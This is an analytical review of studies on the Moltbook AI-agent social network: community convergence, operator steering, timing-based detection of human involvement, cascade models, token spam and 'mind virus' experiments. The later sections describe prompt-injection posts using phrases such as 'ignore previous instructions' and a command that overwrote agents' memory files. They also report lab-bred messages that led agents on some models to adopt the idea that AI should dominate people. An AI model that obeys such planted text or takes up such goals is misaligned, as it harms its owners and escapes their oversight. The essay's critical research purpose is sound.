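Li and colleagues suggest that votes reinforce the sorting, but the link they found between conformity and scores is weak in practice (a coefficient of 0.28). A post with a score of 2 would be expected to score only about 2.26 if its similarity to the submolt's average rose from 0.3 to 0.6, which is a large change in content.

The researchers call conformity the strongest correlate of a post's score because its coefficient was larger than those for length and other factors. But the factors are measured in different units. One unit of similarity covers the whole range from unrelated to identical, whereas one unit of log length is only a 2.7-fold increase in length, so comparing the coefficients can't establish which factor matters most.

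This association could arise because agents prefer conforming posts or because they ignore spam that is also off-topic. For votes to make a submolt more uniform, they would also have to change which posts agents see or which agents stay, and the study didn't test whether they do.

### The four falsification tests

Li and colleagues ran four tests of other explanations for their results.

| Other explanation | Test | Result |
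|---|---|---|
| The link between votes and conformity is chance | Shuffle the scores within each submolt 100 times | The average coefficient falls from 0.28 to 0.0008 |
| Submolts only narrowed to fewer topics | Divide each submolt's posts into five topics and measure convergence within them | C rises in 103 of 170 topics, with 27 significant results |
| The whole site drifted, for example after a model update | Subtract the site's weekly average from every post's vector | C rises in 32 of 42 submolts, significantly in 21 |
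| The trends over time are chance | Shuffle the posts' dates 1,000 times | In 22 submolts, the real trend beats all 1,000 shuffled ones |

Given the first test, the link with votes is unlikely to be due to chance. Given the third, the convergence is unlikely to be due to a uniform drift across the site. The second test is weaker evidence, because most topics showed no significant trend.

The last test is too easy to pass because shuffling treats every post as independent. One account that posted a burst of near-identical messages in April could create a trend that no shuffled version matches. m/technology passed the test with a rise of just 0.0008 a week, which was far from significant in the main analysis.

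None of the four tests distinguishes sorting from adaptation, because a submolt whose agents were steadily copying one another could pass them all. The case for sorting therefore depends on the evidence about long-standing members and newcomers.

### The same accounts in many communities

Agents that write in several communities can make those communities look alike. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* compared five submolts (on consciousness, philosophy, technology, trading and personal confessions) with the subreddits of the same names between 27 January and 9 February. Of the 5,042 agents, 33.8% wrote in at least two of the five submolts, compared with 0.5% of the 81,083 Reddit users. The Reddit users wrote less, but even among the 5,042 most active, the figure was only 2.4%. Some of the remaining gap may exist because the five submolts were a much larger part of early Moltbook than the five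 subreddits are of Reddit.

The researchers trained a classifier to guess which community a text came from, then repeated the test using only authors who had written in a single community. They also measured how much the communities' lists of 200 distinctive words overlapped, on a scale from 0 (no shared words) to 1 (identical lists).

| | Moltbook, all authors | Moltbook, one community only | Reddit, all authors | Reddit, one community only |
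|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses | 60.3% | 80.2% | 74.1% | 73.5% |
| Overlap in distinctive words | 0.340 | 0.194 | 0.221 | 0.253 |

Moltbook's communities, called submolts, were harder for a classifier to tell apart than Reddit's when all authors were included, but easier when agents that wrote in several submolts were excluded. The researchers conclude that the submolts looked alike mostly because they shared authors. This also partly answers the objection that any agent can tailor its writing to a submolt's name. If the agents in several submolts had fully adjusted to each one, removing them shouldn't have helped the classifier so much.

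But the classifier may have learned to recognise agents instead of communities. In a separate test with ten texts from each of 50 authors, the researchers could identify the author 80% of the time on Moltbook and only 30% on Reddit. If an agent writes in just one submolt, recognising the agent is enough to identify the submolt. The researchers don't mention keeping all of an agent's texts in the same set when they split the data for training and testing. Testing the classifier only on agents it had never seen would show how much of the jump to 80.2% comes from recognising communities.

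A decline in shared authorship could also explain some of the growing divergence that Li and colleagues measured. *Form Without Function* found that after Moltbook's February limits on new agents, the average number of communities an agent used on its first day fell from 1.42 to 1.04. If later agents continued to use fewer communities after their first day, submolts would have become more distinct even if no agent changed its style or chose its community more carefully. Li and colleagues didn't track how many agents the submolts shared. Their total of 46,258 agents equals the sum of the 42 submolts' counts, so they appear to have counted an agent again for each submolt it used.

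### Sorting and adaptation on Reddit

Human communities converge by both adaptation and sorting. Waller and Anderson (2020), in *Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms*, found that Reddit became much more politically polarised around the 2016 US election, although few individual users did. New and newly political users contributed disproportionately to the change.

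Language on Reddit looks more like adaptation. Koshy, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Group Socialization in Online Communities*, studied 112 growing subreddits and treated each user's words as a mixture. In simplified form, a user's word frequencies are

> λ × the community's own language + (1 − λ) × the language of communities the user came from

If λ is 1, users fully adopt the local language, and if it is 0, they only bring language from elsewhere. Koshy and colleagues tested both extremes and a mixture on users the model had not seen. The mixture made the best predictions, but full adoption came close, and both did far better than no adoption. Some of that "adoption" is just staying on topic, since a football forum's own language includes the names of football teams.

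The same model would suit Moltbook because many agents wrote in several submolts. Unlike Li and colleagues' newcomer test, it would compare an agent's posts in a new submolt with what that agent had written elsewhere. If agents brought most of their language with them, sorting would be the better explanation. A high λ would mean that agents adjust to each submolt, but researchers would still have to find out whether the agents were copying the submolt's posts or responding to its name.

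## How much of the spread was driven by human operators?

Owners can decide where their agents post, for example by telling them to discuss trading in m/trading. They can also decide what their agents write, and the public data rarely show when they do. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li tries to detect owners' involvement from the timing of posts.

### Ways to steer a motif

An owner can spread a motif most directly by dictating a post. The owner can also write the motif into the agent's personality file. A line about lobsters in that file could affect the agent's posts for months, and the agent would publish them on its normal schedule. *When Agents Talk* (2026) says that owners probably differ in how tightly they control their agents this way.

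Owners may influence their agents without meaning to. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,659 agents with their owners' Twitter accounts on 43 features of topic, values, emotion and style. Agents resembled their owners more than they resembled randomly chosen users. The resemblance held even for agents with no public self-description, which Luo and colleagues take as a sign that agents absorb their owners' habits through everyday use. But an agent with a blank public description can still have a detailed private file, and an owner who wrote the posts by hand would produce the same resemblance.

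Some owners try to prevent repetition. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53. Owners of agents with unusually varied output tended to give them broad, distinctive material and to revise it when the agents started repeating themselves.

One person can also run many accounts. Li found that 6,823 of the first 22,020 active agents (31%) shared a base name with at least two others, including 167 named coalition_node plus different endings. Some of these matches are probably coincidences, because the method ignores endings such as "bot" and "ai". The average of 88 accounts per owner includes the many registered agents that never posted, so it is a poor measure of how common such groups of accounts are among agents that posted.

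Finally, a program can post or comment on the site without an agent. The most likely case in Li's data is the four accounts that wrote 32% of the early comments. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. They posted 99.8% of their dated comments on one day, 5 February. Li concludes that one person controlled all four. However, their comments varied more in meaning than those of a typical account, so several people may have run them, or one person may have used a language model to vary the text.

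### Detecting people by the clock

Li's method relies on the regularity of the heartbeat, which a person's prompts would disrupt. For each account, Li measured the gaps between posts and calculated their coefficient of variation (CoV):

> CoV = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ average gap

An account that posts exactly every four hours has a coefficient of variation (CoV) of 0. One with gaps of one, one, one and thirteen hours has the same average gap but a CoV above 1. Li excluded accounts with fewer than five posts, and didn't count comments because agents often write them in response to something. That left 9,838 of the 55,932 accounts active between 27 January and 10 February.

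| CoV | Li's interpretation | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Autonomous | 584 | 5.9% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Autonomous | 926 | 9.4% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | Human-influenced | 3,722 | 37.8% |
| Above 2.0 | Human-influenced | 1,665 | 16.9% |

Li classifies 15.3% of these accounts as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced. The human-influenced group contains 5,387 accounts, just under 10% of all active accounts in the data. An earlier version of the study, which covered ten days instead of fourteen and accepted accounts with only three posts, classified 26.5% as autonomous and 36.8% as human-influenced.

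### Irregular agents and punctual scripts

Lewis objects that irregular timing doesn't prove that a person was involved. An agent may wake up because another agent mentioned it, or miss check-ins because its owner's laptop is off. It can also check in and decide not to post, which is enough to move it out of Li's autonomous class. If an agent posts at each check-in with probability p, regardless of what it did before, then over many posts

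> CoV = √(1 − p)

An agent that posts at a quarter of its check-ins would have a CoV of 0.87, which Li counts as unclear. Its CoV would fall below 0.5 only if it posted at more than three quarters of its check-ins. Among agents like this with only a few posts, some would have a CoV above 1 by chance.

Changes in settings can have the same effect. On 5 February, in the middle of Li's data, Moltbook shortened the wait between visits from four hours to 30 minutes. An agent with ten gaps of four hours followed by forty gaps of half an hour would have a CoV of about 1.2. Li's method would classify it as human-influenced even if it had posted at every check-in.

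*Form Without Function* examined the 100 most active accounts that were still running in March and found irregular timing in 99 of them. Their median gaps between messages were under four minutes, and the busiest account's was 0.012 seconds, so software was clearly sending the messages. The study used a lower threshold for irregularity (0.7) than Li did and appears to have combined posts and comments, so its results don't directly contradict Li's figures. They do show that an account can be both irregular and automated.

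The method can also classify a human-run account as autonomous, for example when a person puts an advertisement on a timer. Li acknowledges that operators could imitate a heartbeat by scheduling their prompts. Even an agent that runs on its heartbeat may be posting about a subject its owner put in its files. Timing can at best show when a person intervened, so it can't identify who chose the motif.

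Li's sensitivity checks address only some of these objections. Moving the thresholds up or down by 0.1 left the main patterns in place, and removing the four heavy commenters changed little apart from the comment totals. Li also repeated the classification over three-day windows. The autonomous share was 9.2% just before the site shut down in early February, 47.9% just after the shutdown and 39.3% later. Li interprets these swings as evidence that the measure responds to real events. But the last two figures are far above the overall 15.3%, partly because accounts look more regular over short periods. None of the checks used accounts known to be run by hand or by timer, and Li notes that no such data were available.

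Other evidence for the method weakened as the data grew. In the earlier version, the most irregular accounts were more likely than the most regular ones to belong to Twitter users with no followers (28.5% versus 18.3%), and posted more promotional content. Neither link appeared in the later version, although that version used a simpler test of content. Li therefore relies mainly on the shutdown to validate the method.

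### The shutdown as a natural experiment

Li reports that a security breach took Moltbook offline for 44 hours, until 3 February, and that the site reset every agent's login token. The outage served as a natural experiment because it could affect human-prompted and timer-driven agents differently. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that people brought their agents back before the timer-driven agents returned.

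The comparison exaggerates the difference. The 36.9% appears to come from the earlier version, and the later one classifies 54.8% of accounts as irregular. The outage could also have caused some of the irregularity. An agent with ten gaps of four hours and one of 44 hours has a CoV of about 1.5. Any agent that posted steadily before the outage and returned promptly could therefore count as human-influenced, and Li doesn't mention removing the gap.

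It is also unclear which group the theory predicts would return first. If the site reset every token, owners would have had to reconnect timer-driven agents too. But elsewhere Li writes that these agents needed no reconfiguring and resumed first, and treats the high autonomous share after the restart as further support. The restart can't validate the method if either group returning first would count as support.

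Even the dates of the outage are doubtful. Li usually says that it began on 31 January but once gives 1 February, the only date that fits a length of 44 hours. Either way, the outage would have covered all of 2 February. Yet Li counts 101 comments by the four heavy commenters on that day, Lewis quotes posts from that day, and Luo and colleagues downloaded 86,497 posts from the site that day. Moltbook must therefore have been working for at least part of the supposed outage.

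### Six themes and their first posters

Li used keyword searches to find the first post on each of six themes that made Moltbook famous. For each theme, the table shows the timing of the account behind that post and how many times smaller the theme's share of content was after the shutdown.

| Theme | First poster's timing | Fall in share | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.53 times | Human-seeded |
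| Crustafarianism, a religion based on molting | Irregular | 2.88 times | Human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.48 times | Human-seeded |
| Hostility to humans | Unclear (CoV 0.88) | 7.22 times | Human-seeded |
| "My human" | Unknown | 3.93 times | Suggested by the platform |
| Secret languages | Unknown | 1.55 times | Mixed |

Li emphasizes that none of the themes began with a clearly autonomous account. But only four of the first posters could be classified, and 9.2% of active accounts were classified as autonomous in the days before the shutdown. At that rate, four accounts picked at random would include no autonomous ones 68% of the time.

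A fall in share is also weak evidence that people seeded a theme. Li counted a theme as human-seeded if its first poster was irregular or if its share fell by more than half. Hostility to humans met only the second condition. But a theme can also lose share because its novelty wears off or because newcomers write about other things. Promotional posts, for example, rose from 20.1% to 28.0% of the total. The phrase "my human", which Li attributes to Moltbook's instructions, fell further than three of the four themes that Li attributes to people.

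The first post on consciousness shows how hard it is to tell whether a human or an agent wrote something. It discussed error correction in several fields. Li considers it consistent with careful human writing, but language models readily produce such posts too. It probably came from Dominus, the agent behind the early post that mentions "my human". Lewis found that, on the same night, Dominus published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one. A program must have submitted those comments, but Dominus's owner could still have chosen the subject of the post.

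### The exposed database

The timing of an account's posts can't show who wrote them if outsiders could have used the account. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the site's public code contained a database key that let anyone read and change the data, because a security setting was missing. Wiz's researchers could see the login tokens of the site's 1.5 million agents, and anyone with an agent's token could post as that agent. The researchers also confirmed that they could change existing posts by editing one. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the flaw independently. 404 Media reported the flaw in *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* and had verified it independently, according to Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents*.

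Moltbook blocked outside changes at 00:44 UTC on 1 February and closed the remaining known holes within 20 minutes. Someone who had already copied a token could presumably have kept using it until the site reset it. Li dates the first posts on four themes, all of them before the fix.

Wiz established what outsiders could do but not how often they did it, so the flaw doesn't show that any particular post was fake. Because of the flaw, though, researchers can't be certain of the author, wording or votes of any post from those first days. Comparing copies that different archives saved at different times could reveal edits, but it wouldn't show that a new post was published with a stolen token. Owners could still post by hand after the repair, and Wiz's Gal Nagli said there was no way to verify whether an agent or a person had written a post, according to Fortune (2026).

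### What happens after the seed

Even if a person wrote the first joke, other agents may have spread it. Suppose an operator publishes s posts containing a motif, and each use leads on average to r further uses by other people's agents. If r is below 1, the total number of uses is

> s ÷ (1 − r)

If an operator seeds 40 posts and r is 0, those posts are the only uses of the motif. The total rises to 80 uses if r is 0.5 and to 400 if r is 0.9. In the last case, the operator wrote only a tenth of them. Tracing the motif to its first poster would identify the operator in all three cases.

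Li does offer some evidence about the later stage. On average, 91% of the uses of the six themes were posts rather than replies, which Li interprets as broadcasting instead of organic spread. But an agent can read a post at a check-in and publish its own version as a new post, leaving no chain of replies. Li's data also include all the posts collected but only 11.6% of the comments. Posts made up 88.3% of the recorded uses of the consciousness theme, but they would make up less than half if the missing comments mentioned it as often as the collected ones did.

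Li also argues that human influence fades quickly in conversation. In threads started by irregular accounts, the average length fell from 119 words in the opening post to 65 in direct replies and 16 in replies to those. In threads started by regular accounts, it went from 67 to 68 to 38. But word counts don't show whether replies kept the motif, and only 267 threads were deep enough to include.

Lewis traces a case in which agents do seem to have passed on an idea that came from a person's files. AI-Noon assisted a Muslim household, and its setup included religious traditions. On 29 January it explained the isnād, the chain of people who passed down a saying, which Islamic scholars examine link by link to judge whether the saying is authentic. That evening it commented on a post by eudaemon_0, an agent that wrote mostly about security. Within hours eudaemon_0 was using other religious terms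 from AI-Noon's comments, and it later applied the isnād to tracking who had written and checked a piece of software. On 5 February a third agent applied the idea to its own memory files and credited eudaemon_0 by name.

The wider spread is harder to establish. Lewis found the word in 4,618 posts and comments by other accounts, but 69% of those messages mentioned neither AI-Noon nor eudaemon_0. Lewis also counted messages rather than accounts.

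To show that agents spread a motif seeded by an operator, researchers would need to find it among agents with different owners. They could also look for copied changes. If one agent misspells a name in the original joke and later agents repeat the misspelling, they probably copied that agent rather than the original. The motif should also keep appearing after the operator stops promoting it. The four heavy commenters' share of comments fell from 32.1% to 0.5% after their burst on 5 February, so researchers could check whether other owners' agents kept using any of the four commenters' distinctive phrases.

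## What do the measured cascades on Moltbook show?

A motif that an operator plants lasts only if agents with other owners keep passing it on. Two studies searched all of Moltbook for spread between agents, with very different results. In *Molt Dynamics*, Yee and Sharma (2026) counted 10,323 cascades in the site's first three weeks. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked for posts that got other agents to repost them and found almost none that outlasted their original posters.

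### Simple, complex and saturating contagion

Researchers classify contagion by how the chance of adoption changes with the number of exposures. In simple contagion, each exposure carries the same chance, so one can be enough. A cold spreads roughly this way. In complex contagion, people wait until several others have adopted, as many would before joining a strike. In saturating contagion, early exposures raise the chance most and later ones add less and less, perhaps because the reader has stopped noticing them.

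These types are easy to confuse in data. If each exposure carries a chance q, the chance of having adopted after k exposures is

> 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If each exposure has a 10% chance (q) of converting an agent that hasn't yet adopted, 10% of agents will have adopted after one exposure, 19% after two and 65% after ten. The curve flattens because fewer agents are left to convert, even though each exposure is as effective as the last. A flattening curve of total adoption is therefore compatible with simple contagion.

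Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, avoided this problem by setting the number of exposures themselves. They gave an agent a claim about the next day's temperature in Boston, told it how many of its ten peers had accepted it, and measured the probability that the agent would answer "adopt" rather than "decline". With their standard persona, the probability followed an S-shaped curve, as in complex contagion. It stayed low until the number of accepting peers approached a threshold, then rose steeply. For a plausible claim, the threshold was 3 expert peers or 9.4 unreliable ones.

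An agent's persona influenced its decision as much as its peers did. Agents with a credulous persona adopted the claim after hearing that one peer had accepted it, while agents with a hardened persona refused it even when all ten peers had accepted it. A few lines of instructions were enough to change complex contagion into something close to simple contagion, or to prevent contagion altogether.

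Banerjee and Moghaddas then linked 30 agents in networks. On average, 67% of agents came to believe a borderline claim when each agent's neighbours were mostly linked to one another, compared with 43% when the links were close to random. Tight clusters help complex contagion because an undecided agent can hear from several believers at once. However, both models in the study are small and date from 2024, and the experiment gave agents an exact count of their peers' opinions, which Moltbook doesn't provide for a phrase or a joke.

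### How Yee and Sharma counted cascades

Yee and Sharma used the public archive for 28 January to 20 February 2026, which covers 90,704 active agents. They searched for strings of two to five words that multiple agents used. They treated the first agent recorded using a string as its seed and later users as adopters.

Yee and Sharma found 10,000 cascades of wording, 317 of installable skills and 6 of behavioural conventions. Exactly 10,000 looks more like a software limit than a natural total. The low count of conventions may also reflect the detection method more than the agents' behaviour. Yee and Sharma acknowledge that their method may miss subtle changes of style, and Feng and colleagues found shared formats in many submolts.

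The median cascade had 158 adoptions, the average was 322.5 and the largest had 48,858. But the reported total of 8,585,511 adoptions implies an average of 832 per cascade. Perhaps only the total includes repeated uses by the same agent.

The sizes of cascades with at least 104 adoptions followed a power law with an exponent of 2.57, so cascades became about 37 times rarer with each tenfold increase in minimum size. Exponents for information cascades among people usually fall between 2 and 3, so Yee and Sharma suggest that motifs spread among agents in a similar way.

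However, the power law is weak evidence of spreading. In ordinary books, a few words are very common and most are rare, and their counts also follow a rough power law, with an exponent near 2. Counts of two-word and three-word phrases are similarly uneven. So counts of how many agents used each phrase would probably have a long tail even if no agent had read another's posts.

### The fitted curve

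Yee and Sharma next estimated how the chance of adoption depended on k, the number of exposures. They used a logistic regression, which works with the logarithm of the odds:

> log-odds of adoption = −4.88 + 0.328k − 0.0074k²

Converting the log-odds back into probabilities gives the following curve.

| Exposures | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75% |
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 3.2% |
| 10 | 8.8% |
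| 15 | 16.5% |
| 22 | 22.3% (the peak) |
| 30 | 15.4% |
| 40 | 2.7% |

Yee and Sharma call this saturating contagion because the k² term is negative, so each exposure multiplies the odds by less than the one before. But the fitted probability rises by more with each exposure through the thirteenth, as complex contagion predicts. The first exposure adds 0.3 percentage points, the tenth adds 1.4 and the thirteenth adds 1.6. The gains shrink after that.

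The fall after 22 exposures may be an artifact of the equation, because a curve with a negative k² term has to turn down somewhere, whether or not agents lose interest. Exposure also explained little about which agents adopted. The model's pseudo-R² was 0.028, on a scale where 0 means knowing the number of exposures doesn't improve the prediction.

### A survival model with the opposite result

Yee and Sharma also fitted a survival model, which estimates how quickly agents that haven't yet adopted a phrase will do so. In a sample of 100 cascades, each additional exposure was associated with a 47% lower rate of adoption. After ten exposures, the rate would be about 1/590 of the rate with none. By contrast, the logistic curve implies that an agent with ten exposures is almost 12 times as likely to adopt a phrase as an agent with none.

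The two models give opposite directions for the effect of exposure. In the survival model, even the first exposure is associated with slower adoption. Yee and Sharma interpret both results as saturation, but under saturation an extra exposure would still make adoption more likely, only by less than the one before.

Differences in how much agents write could explain part of the conflict. A busy agent uses more phrases and joins more discussions, so it probably also has more recorded contact with other users of a phrase. That would make the logistic curve rise even if agents didn't copy each other. An agent whose owner has switched it off can't adopt a phrase, but its exposures may keep accumulating if its contacts go on posting. Such agents would make exposure appear to reduce adoption in the survival model.

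The most receptive agents also tend to adopt first, which removes them from the comparison. Suppose that half of a group has a 20% chance of adopting a phrase at each exposure and the other half has a 2% chance. At the first exposure, 11% of the group adopts it. By the eleventh, most of the receptive agents have already adopted it, and about 4% of the agents that haven't do so. The adoption rate has fallen by more than half, even though no agent has become less responsive.

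Finally, the two models may have used different sets of agents. The survival data have 286,125 rows, or about 2,900 per cascade, so they must leave out most of the 90,704 agents for any given phrase. Adoptions make up 43% of the rows, while the logistic curve never rises above 22%. Neither model reliably shows how one more exposure affects an agent.

### Cascades without contact

Under Yee and Sharma's rule, the first agent in the archive to write "my human" would be the seed of a cascade, and thousands of others would be its adopters. But the default file about the owner had already given many of those agents the words "your human", so they could have started using the phrase without any contact with each other. Calling the earliest user a seed assumes the copying that the study is meant to detect.

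Exposure is uncertain too, because Yee and Sharma had to infer it from other agents' recorded activity. They probably counted no exposures for some agents that had seen the phrase, and several for some that had not.

In the paper's adoption curve, agents with no recorded exposure to a phrase have a 0.75% chance of adopting it. Among 90,704 agents, that would produce about 680 users, more than twice the size of the average cascade. The rate can't apply to the whole population, or the average cascade would be larger. Still, a small background rate of use is enough to make a phrase look like a cascade of ordinary size.

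The number of cascades is also hard to interpret because strings overlap. A nine-word sentence contains 26 strings of two to five words, so if hundreds of agents post it, it could count as 26 cascades of about the same size unless the software merges them. Yee and Sharma acknowledge that the method misses an agent that rewords another's joke. They could therefore be overcounting cascades of common phrases and undercounting those of ideas.

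It would help to randomly reassign each hour's posts among the accounts active in that hour, and then repeat the analysis. Each phrase would keep its overall popularity and timing, but which accounts used it would no longer depend on their earlier contacts. If the shuffled data produced a similar curve, contact between agents would not explain it.

### The token spam campaign

The most repeated text on Moltbook came from a campaign to mint crypto tokens, mostly under the mbc-20 protocol. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (Ayan, 2026) describes how an agent minted tokens by posting a line of code that named the protocol, the operation, a token such as CLAW and an amount. A program outside Moltbook read these posts and credited the tokens to the agent's account, and an owner who linked a crypto wallet could then claim them. The typical post was 78 characters long, and no one else needed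 to read or answer it for the agent to receive the tokens.

Outside developers adapted the minting protocol from one used on Bitcoin. *The Moltbook Files* found that minting was already the largest topic in the site's first 12 days. Ayan collected 2.19 million posts up to 29 March and found that 62.8% were token operations. The share reached 96% on 9 February, the busiest day.

At first sight, this is the most successful meme in Moltbook's history, since more than 116,000 accounts took part. But the accounts that minted and the accounts that talked were largely different:

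| What the account posted | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Token operations only | 109,959 | 63.7% |
| Ordinary posts only | 56,417 | 32.7% |
| Both | 6,362 | 3.7% |

On 9 February alone, 73,750 accounts published their first post. Few of these accounts can have been long-standing members that picked up minting from their feeds. Ayan attributes the rapid adoption to operators who set up their agents to take part. That explanation makes the operators and the protocol a common cause of the identical posts, although the operators may have copied one another.

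Minting posts matter for Yee and Sharma's results because they peaked during the three weeks the study covered. If the posts stayed in the data, every short string in the minting code could count as a cascade with thousands of adopters. The archive missed most of the posts from the peak day, which would have kept out much of the spam but also made it harder to tell who posted first. The largest cascade in the study had 48,858 adoptions, equivalent to more than half of the active agents. It seems more likely to have been a stock phrase or a piece of minting code than a joke.

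Other spam was even more concentrated in time. *When Agents Talk* identifies two coordinated campaigns between 28 January and 13 February, one of which reached about 5,000 posts in one minute. If 10,000 agents each check in every half hour, only about 333 do so in a given minute, so the burst almost certainly came from scripts. A method that counts every later user of a phrase as an adopter would record the burst as an extremely fast cascade.

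Ayan argues that researchers should separate token operations from conversation before drawing conclusions about agents' social behaviour. This separation affects even basic figures, since only 28% of all posts received a comment, compared with 61% of ordinary posts.

### Posts that ask agents to copy them

Papadopoulos and colleagues did remove the mbc-20 posts. They were looking for what they call mind viruses, ideas or goals that lead the agents that adopt them to pass them on. They had bred such texts in laboratory experiments and wanted to know whether any had spread on the real site. Their search narrowed a collection of posts up to 18 March in four steps:

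1. They started with 1.4 million posts and dropped every post that mentioned mbc-20, which left 0.7 million.
2. They searched for phrases typical of attempts to spread a text or take over an agent, such as "repost this", "modify your soul" and "ignore previous instructions". About 35,000 posts matched.
3. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge which of these were real attempts to spread something. It kept about 2,000 posts by some 400 authors.
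4. They looked for other posts that shared a link or an unusual name with these attempts, repeated ten words in a row from one, or had a similar meaning.

Several clusters from the last step looked like epidemics, but one account or a few had written most or all of the posts in each. When those accounts stopped, the other accounts' posts soon stopped too.

The clearest case was an appeal to post in a submolt called m/askmoltys. It asked agents to describe daily life with their human, to paste the whole appeal at the end of every future post, and to save this rule in memory. Some agents complied, but most of the posts came from seven accounts that posted at the same regular intervals and probably belonged to one person.

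Papadopoulos and colleagues found no sign that the agents that complied had recruited others, but a few such cases could have gone unnoticed. If each post led on average to 0.1 further posts by other agents, a thousand posts from the seven accounts would lead to about 100 posts by agents that had read them, 10 by agents that had read those, and 1 in the next round. The 10 would be hard to pick out on a timeline, and the appeal would still stop spreading soon after the seven accounts stopped posting.

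The only partial exception was Crustafarianism, the religion based on molting. One agent also wrote most of the posts about it, but others kept posting briefly after that agent slowed down. The agent's posts invited other agents to run an installation command that replaced their personality and memory files. Fewer than ten of the posts containing that command came from anyone else. Crustafarianism was also famous outside Moltbook, so some owners may have read about it and sent their agents to join.

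### What the search could not detect

The search makes it unlikely that any explicit call to repost spread widely from agent to agent on Moltbook before mid-March. A self-sustaining epidemic would have continued after its first posters stopped and would have involved many independent accounts. The researchers describe the analysis as rough, and their keywords could have missed a call in unusual wording. But they would have missed its spread only if the copies avoided the keywords too.

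Most memes contain no instruction to repeat them, so the keyword search would have missed motifs such as a joke, a title format or a way of opening a post that agents picked up without being told to. The filter for mbc-20 probably removed some examples too, because it would have dropped any post that named the protocol while complaining about the minting spam.

Ayan's data suggest that agents respond to what they read, at least in comments. The average embedding similarity between a comment and the post above it was 0.182, compared with 0.117 for random pairs. The difference is small, and some of it may arise only because a post and its comments share a submolt. The comparison also covers only one step, from post to comment. Researchers looking for quiet borrowing beyond that step would have to trace a distinctive motif from the comment into the agent's own later posts, and from there to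 agents that had never seen the original.

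## Can an idea pass from agent to agent on its own?

Papadopoulos and colleagues found almost no ideas on Moltbook that agents kept passing on without the original posters' involvement, but they produced this kind of spread in the laboratory. They planted an idea in one agent, put that agent in contact with others, and counted how many adopted the idea and passed it on.

### A coding team with one odd member

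In one set-up, six agents worked on a shared programming project for 30 turns each. Five of them took tasks from a common list, edited files in the same workspace and could send private messages. The sixth, the seed agent, had instructions that described an idea and told it to spread that idea. It could only send messages.

The two benign ideas were that whales need protection and that AI systems deserve moral consideration. The harmful ones were that a particular country should dominate the world and that AI should dominate people. In one run with the whale idea, agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5 began planning a project to record and translate whale calls. Some agents that had heard about the project from the seed agent then recruited teammates themselves.

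The researchers used an agent's memory file to decide whether it had adopted an idea. Near the end of each run, the software warned the agent that it was about to wipe the context window and gave it one last turn to write down what mattered to it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored the file from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as adoption. An agent that merely retold a story about whales scored 1. To score 3, it had to treat the cause as its own, for example by proposing conservation measures that the seed agent hadn't mentioned.

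A meme doesn't need to meet such a strict standard. A joke keeps spreading as long as agents retell it, even if none of them cares about it, so this measure would miss some of the spread that matters on a forum.

### How selection shaped the messages

The researchers couldn't predict which wording would spread, so they refined the seed agent's instructions through repeated selection. The language model Kimi K2.5 wrote variations, and the researchers tested each one in four runs. The versions that led to the most adoption became the starting point for the next generation. The process usually ran for nine generations.

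The results therefore describe the best versions the researchers found after many failures. Selection also made the comparison between models uneven. The researchers bred the benign messages on Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, but the harmful ones only on Gemini, because every attempt on Haiku failed. Other models received messages that nobody had adapted to them.

### Which teams adopted the ideas

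The idea that AI systems deserve moral consideration took hold among agents running on five of the six models tested. Agents running on the sixth, DeepSeek V3.2, didn't record the idea in their memory files, which the researchers attributed mainly to the model's limited abilities.

The idea that AI should dominate people took hold among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. More capable models may resist harmful ideas better, but these models also differ in developer and training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of capability.

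Adoption also depended on who could contact whom. The seed agent could normally write to all five teammates. When it could reach only one, which would then have had to convince the other four, adoption fell sharply because the idea usually stopped with that intermediary. The researchers had bred these messages in teams where the seed agent could reach everyone, so selection hadn't favoured messages that could spread through an intermediary. Much of the spread in those teams came from one agent broadcasting to the rest, as an operator with many accounts might.

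### A chain of agents that keep only their files

To find out whether an idea could outlive its source, the researchers built a chain of short meetings. Each agent had its own isolated workspace, with an empty memory file and a personality file. The software loaded the personality file into the context window at the start of every session, as OpenClaw does, and its text was normally OpenClaw's default. The chain worked as follows:

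1. A carrier (an agent that has adopted the idea) met a fresh agent, and they could exchange messages for ten turns each.
2. A language model read the fresh agent's files to judge whether it had adopted the idea and was likely to pass it on.
3. The software wiped the conversation but left the files. Agents that hadn't adopted the idea dropped out.
4. The new carriers woke up with no memory of the conversation and met fresh agents of their own.

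A hop is one round of meetings. If every carrier met several agents, the number of carriers could grow exponentially and the experiment would soon become too expensive. The researchers therefore fixed the number of meetings per hop, often at 20, and divided them evenly among the latest carriers. The share of meetings that produced a new carrier is an estimate of p, the chance that one meeting passes the idea on.

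### How many meetings an idea needs

If a carrier meets m fresh agents, it produces on average

> r = p × m

new carriers. The idea tends to grow if r is above 1, which means that each carrier must meet more than 1/p agents. For example, if p is 16%, then 1/p is 6.25. With six meetings each, 100 carriers would produce 96 new ones, and after ten rounds the latest group would number about 66. With seven meetings each, it would number about 311.

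The 16% comes from an illustration in the paper, in which one of six meetings succeeds. The measured rates were mostly much higher.

An idea can also die out by chance when r is above 1. Suppose each carrier meets three agents and has a 50% chance of converting each, so r is 1.5. An idea that starts with one carrier will still disappear about 24% of the time, usually in the first few rounds. A few failed chains are therefore weak evidence that an idea can't spread.

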